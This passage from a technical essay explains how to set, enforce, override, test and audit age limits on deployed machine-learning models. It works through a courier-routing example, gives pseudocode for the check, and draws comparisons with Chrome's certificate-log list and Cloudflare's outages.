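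Google later made the limit less likely to take effect. O'Brien (2021) explains in *Dynamically-updatable CT Log Lists in Chrome & Changes to CT Enforcement Window* that Chrome now downloads the list separately from browser updates and checks for a new one several times a day. The 70 days run from the list's timestamp, and Google renews that timestamp every day even if the list hasn't changed. Like The Update Framework's timestamp file, the new timestamp confirms only that nothing newer exists, so a similar daily confirmation for a model snapshot shouldn't reset the model's age.

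Failing open works for Chrome because the browser still checks certificates in other ways, but someone who can block updates for 70 days can remove one layer of protection. Whether a model should fail open or closed depends on what other protection remains without it. An e-mail service whose spam filter is too old can deliver all the mail and let people delete the junk. A factory model that lets a press start only when it detects no hands nearby has to fail closed, keeping the press off until a person takes over.

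### Where the comparison with models breaks down

An expired certificate works as well as it did the day before it expired. Firefox's add-ons hadn't changed on 4 May 2019, so users gained almost nothing from having them disabled. An old model, however, may have become worse than its fallback. These outages therefore show how much harm an unprepared halt can do, but not whether halting an old model is worthwhile.

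Outage reports also can't show how often such outages happen, because companies don't write them about certificates they renewed on time. Kim's study is better in this respect because it counts customers who moved before the deadline.

Unlike O2 or a language-model vendor's customers, the operator of an age limit controls both the limit and the old snapshot. If the halt turns out to be a mistake, the operator can restore the model in minutes, provided they have agreed beforehand who may override the limit. Replacing the model can take much longer than replacing a certificate, because it may need new data, training and checks.

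The alert therefore has to come early enough to leave time for the whole repair. The courier firm gets an alert after three missed runs and halts its model when the data are nine days old. If finding the fault takes half a day, retraining takes two days and checking the new model takes one, the repair takes 3.5 days, and the alert leaves five. But if the alert goes off on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the new model won't be ready until Thursday, after the halt on Wednesday night. An alert after two missed runs would have gone off on Thursday night, so an engineer could have found the fault on Friday and left the retraining to run over the weekend. With the persistent failures assumed earlier, this change would add about one alert a year.

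## Building, testing and overriding the check

The code for an age check is short, and it should run on the machines that serve the model. The steps are:

1. The training program writes the date of the newest training data into the snapshot.
2. Each serving machine subtracts that date from the current time to get the model's age.
3. At the soft limit, the machine alerts people while there is still time for a repair.
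4. At the hard limit, it switches to the fallback.
5. It returns to a model only after loading a snapshot with newer data that has passed its checks.

The date in step 1 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the courier firm has ten depots and the training program records the latest date in its data. If nine depots' feeds fail, the tenth keeps the date current. It is safer to record the latest day for which at least nine depots sent their records.

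Validation can also make the date of a training run misleading. Yan suggests holding back recent data, such as the last seven days, to test a retrained model, then training again on all the data before release. If a team skips the second training, the model's newest training data are, in that example, a week older than the run date suggests.

The serving machine should calculate the model's age each time it runs the check. *Instrumentation*, a guide for users of the monitoring program Prometheus, recommends storing the time of an event and calculating the elapsed time when it is needed. If the training pipeline stored the age instead and then broke down, the stored age would stay the same while the model got older.

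### The check in pseudocode

```
SOFT = 3 days
HARD = 6 days
mode = FALLBACK                         # until the first check succeeds

at start-up and every 10 minutes, on each serving machine:
    s = loaded snapshot
    now = agreed_time()                 # empty if two clocks differ by over 5 minutes
    if s.data_end is missing or not s.passed_checks:
        mode = FALLBACK
        page("snapshot has no data date or has not passed its checks")
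    else if now is empty or now < s.data_end:
        page("clock or data date is wrong")     # mode stays as it was
    else:
        age = now - s.data_end
        mode = MODEL if age < HARD or override_valid(s, now) else FALLBACK
        if age >= SOFT: alert(age, HARD - age)
```

The validation program sets `passed_checks`, and engineers can clear it to withdraw a faulty model at any age.

A snapshot with no date should rarely reach this code, because the machine can reject it before it replaces the live one. After the November 2025 outage, Cloudflare changed its software to reject a file it can't read and keep using the old one, which the company calls failing "stale". Cloudflare mentions no maximum age for the old file. With an age limit, the old snapshot would stay in use only until it reached that limit.

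Programmers should also avoid filling in a missing date automatically. If they use today's date, the model always appears new. If they use zero, many computers read it as 1 January 1970, so the model appears to be more than 56 years old and halts at once.

A wrong clock can make the check halt a model too late or too early. If the clock is two days slow, a four-day-old model appears to be two days old, and only a comparison with a second clock reveals the problem. If it is two days fast, the model halts two days early. The code allows a difference of five minutes because small corrections are normal. Robust Perception, a monitoring consultancy, notes that timestamps can go backwards when a machine adjusts its clock.

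During a clock fault, the code leaves the system in its current mode, because the fault doesn't show whether the model is too old. But if nobody repairs the clock, the age limit stops working, so the alert has to reach someone who will act on it. A device that is out of contact for weeks could instead count its running hours since the last successful check and add them to the model age it calculated at that check.

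### A nightly model with limits of three and six days

Suppose the courier's delivery records for each day are complete at midnight, and a snapshot trained on them goes live at 10 p.m. the next day. The hard limit is six days because the break-even age was 5.6 days. Sunday's snapshot goes live with data through Saturday, but every later run fails.

| Midnight at the end of | Age of the data | Who is told | Time until the halt |
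|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 days | The training team, by e-mail | 4 days |
| Tuesday | 3 days (soft limit) | The engineer on call, at 8 a.m. on Wednesday | 3 days |
| Wednesday | 4 days | The engineer's manager | 2 days |
| Thursday | 5 days | The head of deliveries and the depot managers | 1 day |
| Friday | 6 days (hard limit) | All of them, with notice that the fixed rules are now in control | None |

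The first two rows follow published rules of thumb. The e-mail goes out 26 hours after the last success, the threshold Robust Perception suggests for a daily job because it allows a day plus the job's likely running time. The soft limit follows Prometheus' *Alerting*, which recommends allowing time for at least two full runs before paging anyone, because a single failure shouldn't need someone to step in. For a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour, it suggests a threshold of ten hours. If the courier's daily job takes an hour, the same reasoning puts the soft limit at 50 hours after the last success.

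Wednesday's alert should state the date of the data, the time of the halt and the stage where the pipeline stopped. The engineer then has 64 hours to fix the problem. If the cause is an expired password, the engineer can replace it on Wednesday morning, and that evening's run will put a new snapshot into use.

A harder repair may not fit. The earlier estimate of 3.5 days for finding a fault, retraining and checking would take the firm to 8 p.m. on Saturday, 20 hours after the halt. The soft limit should be no later than

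hard limit − longest likely repair − time until someone starts work.

Here that is 6 − 3.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 days, so someone would have to act on Monday's e-mail. With the persistent failures assumed earlier, the firm would then have to investigate five or six times a year instead of about four. The extra investigations seem worthwhile if long repairs are common.

### Returning to a model after a halt

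The first snapshot after a halt needs more testing than a routine one, because whoever repaired the pipeline may have changed it. *Shadow testing* runs a new model on live inputs without using its output. Uber does this for more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning, then gives each new model a small share of traffic before a full release. The courier could likewise release a new model to one depot before the other nine.

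A halt changes two parts of this process. There is no live model to compare against, so the new snapshot has to beat the fixed rules, not just the expired model. Automatic rollback also needs care, because the last good version is by then over the age limit. With the code above, a machine that rolled back to the expired snapshot would reject it as too old and use the fallback.

### How a limit stops working

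Reinstalling an old snapshot of a model resets its reported age if the age counts from deployment or from a file's creation date. Chrome's 70-day limit on its list of certificate logs once had a similar weakness. It ran from the browser's build date, so a new build with an old list would presumably have counted as new. *Ensure CT is only enforced for Official Chrome Builds* (Sleevi, 2019) switched off the check in browsers that other companies build from the same code, because an out-of-date list could cause connection errors. A model's operator can detect a false reset by plotting the reported age beside the data date. The age should fall only when the data date moves forward.

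Retraining on unchanged data produces a new file but not a more current model. The check still works if the date comes from the records themselves, but not if the training program uses the date of the run or a broken feed sends Monday's deliveries again with Tuesday's date. The number of new records and a fingerprint of the training data that excludes dates should reveal either fault. Yan recommends comparing the new model with the old one to catch large differences, but identical predictions are also suspicious in a model retrained nightly.

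Google gives Chrome's list of logs two version numbers, to distinguish real changes from renewals. O'Brien explains that the first number rises when someone adds or removes a log or changes its status, and the second rises with the automatic daily renewal. An operator could give a model two numbers in the same way, raising the first only for new training data and the second for a repeat test or a reinstallation.

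A whole fleet can also reach its limit at the same moment. The operator can see this in advance by listing every machine's expiry time. To avoid it, the courier could set a five-day limit at five of its ten depots. At five days, the old model is still worth £10 a day more to the whole firm than the rules are, so halting half the depots a day early costs about £5. Any fault in the fallback would then show up at five depots while the other five were still using the model.

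A deadline can do more damage than the old model if it pushes engineers to release a replacement too early. By Friday afternoon, the courier's engineers may have a halt due at midnight and a new snapshot that hasn't finished its tests. If they release the snapshot anyway, the records will show a fresh model and no missed limit. Two Cloudflare outages show the damage a hurried release can do, although neither involved an age limit. InfoQ (2026) reports that the outages, on 18 November and 5 December 2025, both followed configuration changes that were meant to improve security or bot detection and reached the whole network almost instantly. The December outage affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

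Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. An age limit needs a similar safeguard, a rule against shortening release checks to meet the deadline. Engineers will find this rule easier to follow if they can get a short extension for the old model. An auditor can check whether releases made on the last day before the limit had shorter tests or a lower pass mark than usual.

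### Rules for overriding the limit

Some overrides are sensible. In the courier's example, the 3.5-day repair finishes on Saturday evening. Keeping the six-day-old model for Saturday's routes costs £8 more than using the rules, but switching to the rules and back costs £200, so the firm should extend the limit by a day if it believes the repair estimate.

An override should meet these conditions:

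- One named person approves it, preferably someone who answers for the results and isn't on the team whose refresh is late. For the courier, that is the head of deliveries, with a named deputy.
- The approval gives a reason that someone can check later, such as "new snapshot in shadow testing, due at 8 p.m. on Saturday".
- It applies to one snapshot and ends at a stated time without anyone having to cancel it.
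- The system keeps a record that the person who approved it can't edit.

Similar rules apply to emergency access to computer systems. Google Cloud recommends making such access temporary and recording the user's justification. Slides by Wolafka (2019) for a conference of reliability engineers cover what to do when the approval system itself is broken. One person can then act alone with a written justification, which should alert the security team to review it. An age limit needs a similar fallback, because the fault that stopped the refresh may also have disabled the override page.

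The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), which supervises British banks, offers a closer precedent. In a text that preceded its 2023 principles, it set out conditions for using a model as an exception. The exception should be temporary, and senior management should know of and support it. The bank should also adjust the model's results for its weaknesses. For models that perform worse than expected, the regulator asked for a maximum tolerance and for controls such as more frequent monitoring. An operator could attach the same kind of condition to an extension, for example by keeping the bread model in use only while its orders stay within 10% of last week's sales.

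Repeated extensions turn a hard limit into a soft one, even if each seems reasonable. The courier's daily loss from the old model rises from £8 on day 6 to £188 on day 16. Someone who compared only that day's loss with the £200 changeover would extend the limit every morning from day 6 to day 16. Those 11 extensions would cost £1,078 in total.

The firm should therefore cap the extensions. Four one-day extensions are a reasonable maximum, based on the running total of losses used earlier. When the fourth expires, the model halts unless the firm sets a new limit based on new measurements of the model and the fallback. If people extend the limit nearly every time a model reaches it, either the limit is too low or nobody is willing to enforce it. A production manager shouldn't be able to extend the limit at all for a system that protects people from injury, such as the press described earlier.

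### Testing the check before it is needed

The first tests can run on a single machine. An engineer gives it a snapshot with no date, one with a future date, and others aged just below and just above each limit, then changes one of the machine's clocks. To test the hard limit by moving time forward, the engineer has to change both clocks, because changing only one makes the machine report a clock fault and keep its current mode.

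To test the timing, the team can block refreshes on a trial copy of the whole system for a week and record when each alert arrives, who reads it and whether the fallback takes over. Shortening the limits to three and six hours tests the code in an afternoon but doesn't show whether anyone reads alerts on a Saturday. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends sending a test alert through the whole route to the final e-mail, because this causes fewer needless alerts than separate checks on each part. It also recommends a second monitor outside the system, in case the internal one fails completely.

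Rehearsals on live traffic can reveal dependencies that a trial copy lacks. Some software companies use a *brownout*, a deliberate temporary failure before a permanent shutdown, so that anyone still relying on the old service finds out while it is easy to restore. *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* (方, 2026) refers to upcoming tests of this kind for outside software that relies on Chrome's certificate log lists.

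The courier could switch one depot to the fixed rules for one ordinary Tuesday each quarter. Across the firm, a one-day-old model is worth £82 a day more than the rules, so switching one of its ten depots would lose about £8. If changeover costs are proportional to the number of depots, they would add another £20. For less than £30, the firm would learn whether the route sheets print, whether the drivers can follow them and whether the depot can switch back to the model.

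People need practice too, especially with overrides. Cloudflare found that only a handful of its staff could use its emergency access, and that this access gave them few tools. The company built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and tried them with small teams. On 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people. Cloudflare says such drills prepare engineers to use the procedures under pressure. It hasn't published how long the tasks took or what went wrong, so other companies can't use the drill to estimate their own repair times.

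The fallback also needs regular measurement, because the age limit depends on how good the fallback is. A system can run it every day in shadow mode, recording its output without acting on it. Uber built shadow mode into its prediction service in 2021, mainly to test new models. The service can pause shadow models under heavy load, which saves capacity but could leave a fallback untested at the busiest times.

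A shadow forecast for bread can be compared with actual sales. Shadow testing is less informative for the courier, because no van drives the routes that the rules propose. The quarterly rehearsals give some real results, though four days a year at one depot is a small sample. If the rules perform better than the firm expected, it should lower the hard limit.

### What an auditor should check

Uber's safety score, described earlier, shows how an auditor can measure whether safeguards are in place. Besides recent offline evaluations, it counts how much of the code in the company's shared machine-learning repository has unit tests, how many deployments had shadow tests and how many live models have performance monitoring. An operator could score well on all four without ever having tested a halt. An auditor of an age limit should therefore ask for evidence that the limit works:

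1. On a live machine, the data date in the loaded snapshot matches the training records.
2. The reported age keeps rising when the training pipeline is off.
3. A dated calculation supports the hard limit, using measurements of both the old model and the fallback.
4. Past alerts reached a person and left more time than the longest recent repair took.
5. The system has switched to its fallback and back on live traffic within the past six months.
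6. Snapshots released close to the limit passed the same checks as the others.
7. Every override has a name, a reason and an end date, and the number of extensions is small compared with the number of times a model reached the limit.
8. The list of expiry times shows that the fleet won't halt faster than people can respond.
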